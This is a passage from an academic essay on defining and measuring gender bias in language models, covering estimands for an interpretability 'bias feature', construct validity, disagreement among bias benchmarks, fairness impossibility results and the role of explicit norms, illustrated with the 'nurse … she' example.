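Agreement between annotators doesn't settle such arguments. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) discusses researchers who label text with language models and check the labels against those of trained people. Agreement shows that the labelling is reliable, but people and models may be responding to the same misleading cue. In one study that Pita cites, ChatGPT and human raters scored transcripts of speed dates for romantic attraction. Their scores correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but at only about 0.12 with whether the couple exchanged contact details.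 Both had treated negative words as a sign of rejection, although in these conversations such words weakly predicted attraction. Similarly, if a hundred annotators all labelled "nurse … she" as biased, we would know that they shared a definition but not what it was.

### Three estimands for the bias feature

Interpretability adds a complication because its claims concern what happens inside a model as well as what comes out. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) propose that anyone who makes such a claim should state the estimand, the class of interventions and the equivalence class. The class of interventions is the set of changes to the model that the claim is about. The equivalence class is the set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart, such as the solid and hollow planets in the satellite example.

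They sort estimands using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which rises from association to intervention to counterfactual. Evidence from a lower rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. Their running example is a model that refuses harmful requests, where $h$ is the activations at some layer and $y$ is whether the model refuses.

An associational question is about whether the activations predict refusal ($p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$). If they do, a probe can read refusal from this layer, but the layer may play no part in producing it. An interventional question is about what happens when the researcher replaces the activations with a fixed value $\tilde{h}$, which Pearl writes as $do(h := \tilde{h})$. The researcher compares $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$ with the ordinary rate of refusal. A difference shows that changing this layer changes refusal under the conditions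 tested. It doesn't show that this is the only mechanism, or that the effect would hold for a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round the refusal). A counterfactual question is about one case that has already happened. For a prompt on which a jailbreak worked, what change to the activations would have made the model refuse? The answer applies to that prompt and may not carry over to others.

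"Is this the bias feature?" can be a question of any of these types. Let $f$ be the activation of the feature at the occupation word, and let $s(x)$ be the share of "she" after prompt $x$, which is $p(\text{she})$ divided by $p(\text{she}) + p(\text{he})$. Three candidate estimands are

$$\tau_{\text{assoc}} = E[s(x) \mid f > 0] - E[s(x) \mid f = 0]$$

$$\tau_{\text{int}} = E[s(x) \mid do(f := 0)] - E[s(x)]$$

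$$\tau_{\text{cf}} = s_{f \leftarrow 0}(x_0) - s(x_0)$$

where $E$ is an average over prompts, $x_0$ is one particular prompt and $s_{f \leftarrow 0}(x_0)$ is the share it would have produced with the feature off. The following invented results for four prompts show how far apart these can be.

| Occupation | Feature active? | Share of "she" | Share of "she" with the feature off |
|---|---|---|---|
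| nurse | yes | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| librarian | yes | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| plumber | no | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| engineer | no | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The share of "she" averages 0.75 where the feature is active and 0.2 where it isn't, so the association is 0.55 and the feature looks like a strong candidate. But switching it off has no average effect, since the mean over the four prompts stays at 0.475. For the nurse prompt alone, switching it off lowers the share by 0.3. Three researchers could therefore report that the feature is closely tied to gendered pronouns, that it has no effect on them, and that it is responsible for a third of the model's preference for "she" after "nurse", and each would be right about their own estimand. Effects in a real model would rarely cancel exactly, but an average can easily hide effects that differ from prompt to prompt.

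The counterfactual is harder to specify than the intervention because it also requires a decision about what to hold fixed, as Joshi and colleagues point out. When a researcher reruns the nurse prompt with the feature off, later layers receive different inputs and may partly compensate. If the researcher lets them respond, the share might fall to 0.6, and if the researcher holds them at their original values, it might fall to 0.4. Either number could answer the question "What would the model have written without this feature?" The researcher must also choose a class of interventions, because setting the feature to zero, setting it to its average and holding it at five times its maximum, as Templeton and colleagues did, can have different effects.

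Papers often leave these choices to the reader. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers on the internals of models and compared the type of evidence behind each claim with the type its wording suggested. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence. For example, researchers might report a probing result by writing that a layer "encodes" a concept, which many readers will take to mean that the model uses it. The figure is rough because Joshi and colleagues inferred the strength of a claim from its verbs, which researchers use in different ways. They also counted only potential mismatches, so the figure doesn't show whether the findings themselves were wrong.

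### What construct validity demands

The three estimands all concern the share of "she", so anyone using them to study bias still has to argue that this share measures it. Psychologists have developed three main accounts of what such an argument must show. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares these accounts as foundations for testing language models.

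Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed the oldest of the three in 1955. They argued that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a set of stated relations to other constructs and to observable things. A measure is valid to the extent that its results fit those relations. A network for gender bias might predict that models with a high score write different reference letters for men and women, that retraining on balanced text lowers the score, and that a model does not score higher merely because it is larger. If the predictions fail, the researcher has to revise the measure or the network.

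In 1989, Samuel Messick shifted attention from the test to what people conclude from it, in an account that Michael Kane later refined. The question became whether the evidence and assumptions support a particular interpretation or use of the score, including its ethical consequences. A ratio of 0.14 may be good evidence that a model will usually write "she" for a nurse, but poor evidence that it will treat male applicants for a nursing job unfairly.

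Denny Borsboom's 2004 account is the simplest, but its conditions are the hardest to meet. A test validly measures an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. The attribute must exist because something that doesn't exist cannot cause anything. A thermometer meets both conditions, since heat exists and makes the reading rise. A bias score fails if nothing in the model corresponds to the word "bias", however well the score correlates with other scores. In the terms of the previous section, "Does this score measure the model's bias?" presupposes that the model has such an attribute, and needs a corrective answer if it does not.

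Freiesleben argues that Cronbach and Meehl's account suits research on language models best. He objects to Borsboom's account because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than behave in ways that resemble human reasoning. Interpretability research could in principle identify such an attribute, but he finds that so far it has mainly identified mechanisms for narrow things such as Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. He objects that Messick and Kane concentrate on what people infer from a score and give little help in saying what the construct is, though Kane himself accepted that theoretical constructs usually need a network. Cronbach and Meehl's account is also easier to apply to models than to people, because psychologists struggle to test the same people on dozens of constructs, while a researcher can easily run one model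 on dozens of benchmarks and so fill in a much richer network.

Borsboom had already objected that few, if any, psychological terms can be defined by their relations alone. Freiesleben replies that the networks psychologists used were too simple, and that language models show how much relations between words can capture. His argument is persuasive for capabilities such as reasoning, where researchers can start from a well-tested theory of human cognitive abilities and adjust it. For bias in a language model, they would have to build most of the network themselves.

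His recommendation also works better for benchmarks than for asking where bias is located. Someone who asks which neurons hold a model's bias has already accepted Borsboom's precondition, because only something that exists in the network can be located there. Correlations between scores could show that some models are more biased than others without implying that any component of a model is its bias.

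### One word, several quantities

Researchers have used "gender bias" to refer to many different quantities. *Taking a Step Back* (van der Wal, 2026), a doctoral thesis on bias in language models, lists five well-known measures.

| Measure | What the researcher computes |
|---|---|
| Bias direction | where a word's vector falls between a group of words like "woman" and "she" and a group like "man" and "he" |
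| CrowS-Pairs | whether the model gives a stereotypical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical one that breaks the stereotype |
| StereoSet | whether the model prefers stereotypical continuations to anti-stereotypical ones, with irrelevant continuations as a control |
| STS-B for gender | whether the model rates a sentence about a nurse as closer in meaning to the same sentence about a woman than about a man |
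| WinoBias | whether the model works out whom a pronoun refers to more accurately when the answer fits the stereotype |

A model could do badly on one of these measures and well on another without contradiction. For example, its vector for "nurse" might lie close to "woman", which would count as bias on the bias-direction measure. The same model might still use grammar correctly to work out that "he" refers to the nurse in a particular sentence, which would count against bias on WinoBias. "How biased is this model?" therefore has no single answer until someone picks a measure or a rule for combining several.

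This variety would matter less if researchers always said which quantity they meant. Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues criticised the field in 2020 for lacking a clear conception of bias, and van der Wal reports that there is still no consensus. He doesn't think researchers need one, as long as they are open about their assumptions.

The problem extends well beyond bias. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 reviewers examined 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading conferences. Of these articles, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the phenomenon has many possible definitions or no clear one, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that was both stated and widely agreed. About half of the articles (53.4%) offered evidence that their benchmark measured what they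 said it did. Pairs of reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so these percentages are approximate. A contested definition is also much better than none, because a reader can at least see what the benchmark counts.

Different measures of bias might still rank models alike, which would be evidence of convergent validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent and largest test of this. The study ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, and correlated the models' rankings. Eight benchmarks were excluded because they barely separated the models or had formatting problems. Rankings agreed fairly consistently across capability benchmarks that shared a concept, but correlations between rankings on bias benchmarks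 were often near zero or negative.

A benchmark's question format seemed to affect models' rankings more than its subject did. Models' rankings for gender bias on one benchmark were closer to their rankings for racial bias on the same benchmark than to their rankings for gender bias on another. In a separate analysis of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, two benchmarks tended to agree more if they shared a scoring format, and this effect was about twice as large as the effect of sharing a concept.

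Desai and colleagues also looked closely at two of the bias benchmarks. One of them, BBQ, contains questions about social situations, such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype or may just be reasoning badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by a margin of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters in practice because companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model.

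In DecodingTrust-Fair, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from a list of attributes that includes race and gender, and it loses points when its predictions differ between groups. Scores correlated negatively with knowledge benchmarks, and this correlation was stronger by 0.14 than the one with bias benchmarks. Models with more knowledge of real inequalities may predict larger gaps and so score worse. If so, the benchmark counts as bias some of what another researcher would count as knowledge, as Vig and colleagues' ratio may do in the nurse example.

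Smaller studies support this. *BiAxisBias* (2026) notes that conclusions about models change with a prompt's wording, its format and the design of the answers. It therefore keeps the stereotypes fixed, deliberately varies these conditions and estimates a model's bias across a declared range of them, which in effect makes that range part of the estimand. *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) studied stereotypes from Nepali culture. It found a consistently weak and often negative correlation between how far models agreed with a stereotype when asked and how far they reproduced it when completing text.

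*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gave models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. The scores related to one another roughly as psychological theory predicts, with a correlation of 0.47 between sexism and racism, for instance. But models that behaved in the most sexist or racist ways on practical tasks tended to get the lowest sexism and racism scores on the questionnaires. Anyone who follows Cronbach and Meehl therefore needs to include links to behaviour in the network, because one made up only of questionnaires would have looked sound. Van der Wal cites four earlier studies, from 2021 and 2022, in which measures that should have captured the same bias showed no positive association.

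Weak correlations do not prove that bias is an incoherent construct. The instruments may be poor, or there may be several kinds of bias that should be named separately. A composite can also be useful when its parts are unrelated. Desai and colleagues cite the Apgar score for newborns, which combines five signs that need not correlate. Doctors can use it because they know which signs it includes and how to add them up. If a benchmark doesn't define bias, nobody can tell whether a low correlation reflects a bad measurement or a different concept.

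### Demands that cannot all be met

A definition can fail even when every part of it is precise, because the parts can contradict one another. A well-known example is the fairness of risk scores. The US justice system uses a system called COMPAS to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Jacobs and Wallach note that its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The company behind it replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why a score can be fair in one of these senses and unfair in the other.

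Consider a classifier that flags some people as likely to reoffend. Three rates describe its mistakes and successes:

- the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who do not reoffend that it flags anyway
- the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people who do reoffend that it misses
- the positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who do reoffend.

Let $p$ be the base rate, the proportion of a group that reoffends. In a group of $N$ people, $pN$ reoffend, and the classifier correctly flags $pN(1-\text{FNR})$ of them. For every correct flag there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ mistaken ones. Multiplying these gives the number of mistaken flags, and dividing by the $(1-p)N$ people who do not reoffend gives Chouldechova's identity:

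$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR})$$

Suppose the classifier has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both group A and group B, but half of group A reoffends and only a fifth of group B does. With 1,000 people in each group, the numbers are as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| Mistaken flags | 100 | 40 |
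| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

People who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged by mistake in group A as in group B. Because the groups have different base rates, the identity implies that the developer cannot remove this gap without making the PPV or the FNR unequal. If fairness requires all three rates to be equal, then no classifier here that makes both correct and mistaken flags can be fair. The only exceptions are extreme, such as a classifier that never flags anyone by mistake. We can know this without inspecting a real classifier, so it would be pointless to search inside one for the component that prevents it from being fair in all three ways.

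Fairness is still a meaningful idea, because each requirement is well-posed by itself. Anyone with the data can check whether the false positive rates are equal, or whether the predictive values are. Demanding all of the requirements together is incoherent only when the base rates differ, and whether they differ is also an empirical question. If the police arrest people in group A more readily for the same behaviour, part of the gap between 0.5 and 0.2 may come from measuring reoffending by arrests.

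The demand can also be met if "equal" means "nearly equal". Suppose better data raises the PPV to 0.95 in both groups and leaves the FNR at 0.2. The false positive rates fall to about 0.042 and 0.011. One is still four times the other, but they are now only about three percentage points apart, so they would satisfy a definition that tolerates a gap of five points. Someone has to choose the tolerance and decide whether it applies to the difference or the ratio.

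The incompatible demands on the nurse sentence can be treated in the same way. Suppose that wherever writers follow "The nurse said that" with one of the two pronouns, it is "she" nine times in ten. A model that gives the two equal probability then pays a penalty, on average, of

$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

per pronoun, compared with one that predicts as well as possible. (Bits here measure how much worse the model's predictions are.) A model that gives "she" a share of 0.75 pays only about 0.10 bits, so a researcher who says how much accuracy they would give up for a more even split has described a model that could exist.

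## Stating which processing would be legitimate

Suppose a researcher has chosen an estimand, the share of "she" after "The nurse said that", and has measured it at 0.9. To judge whether 0.9 is biased, they also need to know what an unbiased model would have done. The second check is therefore to write down a norm, a standard for which uses of information by the model are legitimate. A norm might allow the model to use everything it has learned about how people write, or it might forbid guessing anyone's gender from their job.

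### Bias as departure from a norm

The philosopher Thomas Kelly develops this idea in his book *Bias* (2022), arguing that objectionable biases are systematic departures from objective norms or standards of correctness. Referees who tend to favour one team are biased, because a referee ought to be impartial. A referee who makes mistakes at random is just bad at the job. A coin is biased if it lands heads more often than a fair coin would, but calling it biased doesn't criticise it.

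The account also explains why arguments about bias so often go unresolved. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, a survey of the philosophical literature, notes that people who accept different norms tend to see bias in each other. They judge their own conduct by their own norms and find little wrong. The two researchers who disagree about the nurse sentence could easily be in this position.

Kelly's definition seems to cover too much, because some systematic departures from a norm are not biases. Someone who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle" departs systematically from a standard, but nobody would call that a bias. A critical review of *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds the example of a basketball referee who blames the attacking player for collisions that the defender caused, equally often for both teams. Kelly replies that he is offering an explication, a sharpened version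 of the everyday concept that may differ from ordinary usage at the edges. The reviewer doesn't think this is enough. But to justify skipping this check, someone would need to show that a bias can be objectionable without departing from any norm, and these examples don't show that.

In machine learning, "bias" has a sense that implies no criticism. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that no program can generalise from examples without bias. His definition, which Gordon and desJardins quote, counts as bias any basis for choosing one generalisation over another, other than strict consistency with the examples. Suppose a model's training text never contains "The phlebotomist said that". Every prediction about the next word is consistent with that text, so the model needs a further assumption to make one, such as that words found in similar sentences behave alike. Every language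 model is therefore biased in Mitchell's sense, and we can know this without examining any of them.

Johnson and the philosopher Louise Antony have extended this into a general account, on which a bias is whatever leads a system to one conclusion when the evidence fits several. Human vision, for example, interprets shading as if light came from above, so a shaded circle on a flat page can look like a bump. Kelly, in *In Defense of Bias* (2025), answers that many standard cases of bias are not best understood this way. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, doubts that the word has a non-critical sense. Interpretability researchers don't have to take a side, because Johnson accepts that a neutral account needs a further theory to separate bad biases from good ones. On either account, saying that a model has an objectionable bias relies on a norm.

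### Three statements about nurses

Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, shows why a model's training text doesn't supply the norm. He gives three statements that he takes to be true of nurses in the United States today:

- nurses are healthcare workers
- most nurses wear blue when they are working
- most nurses would choose a dress for a formal event.

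Working in healthcare is part of the meaning of "nurse". Nurses wear blue only as a matter of current practice, but nobody minds if a person or a program uses this fact to pick out the nurses in a hospital. The statement about dresses is also a fact about current practice, but using it is often wrong. At a party, it would be inappropriate to assume that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit, even if the statistics supported the guess.

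A language model learns from which words appear near each other. "Nurse" appears more often near "hospital" than near "theater" because of what the word means, and more often near "she" than near "he" because most nurses are women. The model learns both facts as frequencies. Suppose that 90% of nurses wear blue to work and 90% wear a dress to formal occasions. The two figures don't show that we may use the first to guess a stranger's job but should not use the second.

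Resnik draws a much larger conclusion, that harmful bias is inevitable in language models as developers now build them. Developers usually try to reduce it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developers adjust the model towards the preferred answers. He objects that the raters follow instructions written by the developers, and that norms change (in the 1930s there was a stigma against wearing glasses). The training also penalises large departures from the original model, because without that penalty the model can start to produce gibberish that scores well. He cites 2024 work by Hofmann and colleagues, in which models described African Americans in positive terms when asked directly but still showed prejudice against their dialect.

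In one of the replies Resnik prints, someone asks how he knows that models do not learn to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable inferences. He concedes that he has no proof, but holds that a model's answers to direct questions would not be enough evidence against him. The reply is stronger than he allows, because training text also contains people objecting when someone assumes that a woman is a nurse, and a model can learn from how often they object. It would then have information about which inferences people criticise, although people disagree about this and somebody would still have to decide whose standard the model should follow. Resnik therefore overstates his case when he writes that models have no basis for telling the three statements apart. He is still right about the narrower point that the rate at which "she" follows "nurse" doesn't show whether using that rate is acceptable.

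Another reply concerns whether anyone has shown that biased models cause real harm. He was surprised to find few systematic studies of harm outside the laboratory, but he thinks evidence of possible harm justifies caution, as it does for drugs. Some readers thought his thesis obvious because no person or machine has a view from nowhere, and he largely agrees. Others point out that people are biased too, and he answers that we have long experience of countering human bias and that developers can change a design. He accepts that his conclusion depends on assumptions that may not always hold, including that developers train on a huge and largely unselected body of human text.

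### A formula with a place for the norm

Resnik also proposes two formulas, which use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_o P(o)\,\ln\frac{P(o)}{Q(o)}$$

The sum runs over the possible outputs $o$. The divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

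His first formula captures bias in a neutral sense, as a tendency to ignore the case at hand. Leaving out a symbol for the model's internal structure, it is

$$B = \frac{1}{D\big(P_f(o \mid a)\,\|\,P_f(o)\big)}$$

where $f$ is the model, $a$ is the input, and $P_f(o)$ is the distribution of outputs when the input is ignored. If the input makes little difference to the output, the divergence is small and $B$ is large. A model that gives "she" and "he" equal probability after every occupation would have infinite bias on this definition. Vig and colleagues' ratio would score the same model as perfectly unbiased.

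The second formula is for harmful bias:

$$B_h = \frac{1}{D\big(P_f(o \mid r_f(a))\,\|\,P_f(o \mid r_n(a))\big)}$$

Here $r_f(a)$ is the model's representation of the input, and $r_n(a)$ is that representation without any information that would be normatively unacceptable to use. A researcher with full access to a model could in principle record $r_f(a)$ and run the model from it, but could not work out $r_n(a)$ from the network alone, because someone has to say which information is unacceptable.

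As printed, the formula runs in the wrong direction. Take a model that gives "she" a share of 0.9 after "nurse", but 0.5 once we remove the association between jobs and gender. The divergence is 0.368, so $B_h$ is about 2.7. A second model gives 0.6 with the association and 0.5 without it. It relies on the barred information much less, but its divergence is 0.020 and its $B_h$ is about 50. A model that ignored the barred information completely would have infinite harmful bias. The inverse suits the first formula, where bias means that two distributions are too similar. In the second, bias means that they differ, so the divergence itself is the natural measure:

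$$D_h = D\big(P_f(o \mid r_f(a))\,\|\,P_f(o \mid r_n(a))\big)$$

The same inverse appears in Resnik's preprint, so the journal did not introduce it. His argument about the three statements doesn't use the formula, so it is unaffected.

With the corrected version, $D_h$ for the nurse sentence depends on which norm we use to fill in $r_n$. If the norm forbids inferring gender from occupation, the first model has a $D_h$ of 0.368. If the norm forbids only the use of a gender that the text has stated, there is nothing to remove from "The nurse said that", and the same model has a $D_h$ of 0.

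### Choosing a reference distribution

Removing information from a representation is difficult, so researchers more often compare a model's outputs with a reference distribution, which they assume an unbiased model would produce. Choosing this distribution means choosing a norm. Suppose again that the model's share of "she" after "nurse" is 0.9. The table compares this share with three invented references.

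| Share of "she" in the reference | Possible reason for choosing it | Divergence from the reference, in nats | Direction of the skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | occupation should not affect the pronoun | 0.368 | towards "she" |
| 0.9 | the model should match how people write | 0 | none |
| 0.95 | the model should match who works as a nurse | 0.021 | towards "he" |

The last divergence, for example, is

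$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.95} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.05} \approx -0.049 + 0.069 \approx 0.021$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so it does not show in which direction the model differs from the reference, and a researcher has to report that separately. Here the direction depends on the reference, because the model favours "she" relative to an even split but "he" relative to a reference of 0.95.

The figure of 0.368 nats equals 0.53 bits, which is also the penalty a model incurs for giving the pronouns equal probability when writers use "she" nine times in ten. The same number measures either how badly an even-handed model predicts or how biased a good predictor is, depending on whether we take the text or even-handedness as the standard.

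More data would make the estimate of the model's share more precise, but wouldn't establish what the share ought to be. Suppose the researcher can't see the model's probabilities and estimates the share from completions that contain one of the two pronouns. The 95% confidence interval around 0.9 runs from about 0.84 to 0.96 with 100 completions, and from about 0.894 to 0.906 with 10,000. Only the larger sample rules out 0.95 as the model's true share. A survey of the workforce could show that 95% of nurses are women, but not that a pronoun in a sentence about an unknown nurse should follow that proportion.

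### The world as it is or as it should be

Many published tests of bias don't specify the intended comparison. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) sorts benchmarks for language models by what makes an answer correct. In a descriptive benchmark, the correct answer follows from facts. One example is the question of which item a US clothing store that bans headwear may refuse to let an interviewee wear. The answer is the baseball cap and not the hijab, because US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religious practice. In a normative benchmark, the correct answer follows from a value the designers have adopted, such as the principle that loan decisions should not vary with an applicant's race.

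In a correlation benchmark, the prompt leaves open whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. A common example compares how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". In 2019, researchers looked for any difference between the occupations the model produced. In 2021, researchers asked whether the model exaggerated the differences in real employment. A model that reproduced the real differences exactly would look biased on the 2019 test and unbiased on the 2021 test. The prompt gives no reason to prefer either standard, since a person could complete it to describe the labour market or to write a story.

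The prompt "The nurse said that" belongs in this category. A descriptive question on the same subject would be whether most nurses in the United States are women. A normative one would be whether a program that drafts reference letters should write "she" for a nurse whose gender it has not been given. Wang and colleagues still consider correlation benchmarks useful for finding things worth investigating. They also point out that an association can be harmful in one use and necessary in another, since a model has to associate women with shopping to recognise the stereotype.

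A review of 37 papers that introduced fairness benchmarks found that most of the benchmarks rewarded a model for treating all groups identically. The review's text gives the figure as 32 of 37 benchmarks, but its table splits some benchmarks into parts and gives 32 of 40 parts. Of those 40 parts, 23 were correlation tests. Only three required the model to distinguish between groups and also made clear what the correct answer depended on.

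To fill the gap, Wang and colleagues built four descriptive and four normative benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. For half of the questions in each benchmark, the correct answer distinguishes between two groups. Let $A$ be the number of these on which the model picks the correct group, $B$ the number on which it picks the wrong group, and $C$ the number on which it treats the groups alike. For the other half, the groups should be treated alike, and $D$ and $E$ count the mistakes in favour of one group or the other. The two metrics are

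$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{A+B+C}, \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A+D+E}$$

DiffAware is the share of real differences that the model recognises. CtxtAware falls when the model draws distinctions where it shouldn't. A model that always distinguished between groups, and picked the correct group whenever there was one, would score 1 on DiffAware but 0.5 on CtxtAware. Random guessing would score about a third on both.

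Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored highest on two popular fairness benchmarks, with at least 0.95 out of 1, but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new metrics. More capable models had higher CtxtAware, but capability didn't correlate with DiffAware. Asking models to give unbiased answers lowered DiffAware in nearly every case. For instance, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. The instruction didn't define "unbiased", and the models tended to respond as if it meant ignoring differences, including real ones.

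The descriptive and normative results need different interpretations. A model's error about employment figures is an error regardless of anyone's values. But one of the normative benchmarks asks whether there should be a greater effort to increase the representation of certain groups among management analysts, and marks "Black Americans" as correct. Someone who opposes affirmative action would mark that answer wrong, so a low score may reflect a different norm rather than a lack of knowledge. Wang and colleagues accept that users may hold other values and advise against averaging across the benchmarks. Their normative scores are best read as measures of agreement with a stated norm, which is more than a correlation benchmark offers.

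In a follow-up, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, on the normative half of these benchmarks. They suspected that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. They had each model decide whether group membership should matter to a question before answering it. This gave the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark.

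The improvement may partly reflect a general push towards drawing distinctions. Group membership mattered in exactly half of the questions, but Llama-3-8B classified it as relevant in at least 98.9% of them on every benchmark. DiffAware covers only the questions where a distinction is correct, so a tendency to draw distinctions raises the score. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the model's first-stage decision with the correct one or its opposite, but this made little difference to the final answers on two of the four benchmarks.

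To find the neurons involved, they also gave seven open models the same question with either the correct or the opposite first-stage label and recorded which neurons changed most. They then switched off the neurons associated with the correct label, using the affirmative action benchmark. DiffAware fell by about 17% on average where a distinction was correct, and accuracy fell by about 35% where equal treatment was correct. Switching off the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect.

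This is good evidence that the neurons affect the answers. But Zhang and colleagues could describe some of these neurons as supporting difference awareness only because the benchmark had already labelled certain distinctions as fair. An opponent of affirmative action could accept every measurement and still call the same neurons a source of bias.

### Admissions at Berkeley

A norm can also concern how information reaches a decision. A well-known example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and J. William O'Connell analysed in 1975. For autumn 1973, the university admitted about 44% of the men who applied and about 35% of the women. When Bickel and his colleagues compared men and women within each department, the apparent disadvantage to women largely disappeared, because women had applied more often to departments that rejected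 most applicants of either sex.

Statistics textbooks often print the figures for the six largest departments. Two of them are enough to show the effect.

| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Department A | 512 of 825 (62%) | 89 of 108 (82%) |
| Department F | 22 of 373 (6%) | 24 of 341 (7%) |
| Both together | 534 of 1,198 (45%) | 113 of 449 (25%) |

Women did better than men in each department but much worse overall, because about three quarters of them applied to department F. We can model an applicant's gender as affecting the decision along two paths. One is direct, as when a committee treats similar applications from men and women differently. The other is indirect, since gender affects which department people apply to, and that affects their chance of admission.

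If both paths count, women were at a disadvantage of about 19 percentage points. If only the direct path counts, we have to compare men and women who applied to the same departments. If each department had admitted women at the same rate as men, about 19.4% of the women would have got in. In fact 25.2% did, so on this measure women had an advantage of about 6 points. The same table therefore supports a finding of bias against women or in their favour, depending on which paths count.

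Computer scientists have built this choice into formal definitions of fairness. Niki Kilbertus and colleagues proposed in 2017 that the analyst should name the "resolving" variables, through which we accept that gender may influence the outcome. Silvia Chiappa's 2019 definition asks whether the decision would have been the same if the person's gender had been different along the unfair paths only. Under both definitions, the analyst has to say which paths are acceptable before calculating anything. The analyst therefore has to assume that department choice is a legitimate path, since no admissions figures could establish it.

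Facts can still bear on the premise. If lecturers had told women not to apply to department A, most people would be less willing to treat the women's choice of department as acceptable. But people who agreed that this had happened could still disagree about whether it made the admissions process biased, or only the advice given beforehand. Johnson discusses a similar case, in which an admissions officer looks only at test scores and never sees an applicant's gender. If women score lower because they have had less access to test preparation, gender still affects the decision through the scores. She argues that this could count as gender bias even though the officer has no view about women.

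Paths inside a neural network raise the same issue. In "The nurse, Mr Patel, said that", information about gender can reach the pronoun that follows from both "Mr" and "nurse", and a researcher could use patching to estimate how much each contributes. Nearly everyone would accept the influence of "Mr", but the two researchers' original disagreement was over whether to accept the influence of "nurse".

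### If some norms are objectively correct

Kelly's definition refers to objective norms. If such norms exist, as moral realists believe, then a question about bias may have an answer even when nobody has stated the norm. Researchers could then be wrong about the norm, not just unclear about it. For example, someone who chose a reference of 0.5 because it made the calculation easy might have chosen the wrong one.

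Even if realism is true, experiments on the network would not reveal the correct norm, and researchers should still state which norm they used so that readers can check it. Realism also does not imply that one norm covers every case. The correct norm might allow a linguist's tool to reproduce how people write about nurses but forbid a letter-writing program to guess a nurse's gender. If so, "Is this completion biased?" would still have no answer until someone said what the model was for. Genuine norms might also conflict, as the requirements on risk scores do when base rates differ.

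People who agree that there are genuine norms can still disagree about which ones they are. Suppose that 90% of nurses are women, but writers use "she" for nurses 95% of the time, and a model trained on their text gives "she" a share of 0.95. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kelly accepts a norm of accuracy, which people can violate even when they believe exactly what their evidence supports. By that norm, the model is biased about who works as a nurse. The reviewer thinks that the genuine norm is to follow the evidence, and that people who once believed the Sun went round the Earth were mistaken but not biased. The model has only its training text to go on, so it is not biased by the reviewer's norm. Measuring its share of "she" more precisely would not show which philosopher is right.

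## Checking whether the concept can vary independently

Suppose a researcher has stated an estimand and a norm. The norm forbids the model to use a stereotype about nurses but allows it to use what it has learned about how people write. The third check is whether the stereotype could change while the permitted processing stayed the same. If the researcher can describe such a case and then find or build one, they can test which of the two affects the pronoun. If nobody can describe such a case, the norm forbids and permits the same thing.

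### Minimal pairs

The simplest way to separate two concepts is to use a minimal pair, two inputs that differ only in the concept being tested. To test whether a model's reference letters depend on gender, a researcher could give it the same employment record twice, once for "Mr Patel" and once for "Mrs Patel". If the letters differ by more than chance, the title caused the difference.

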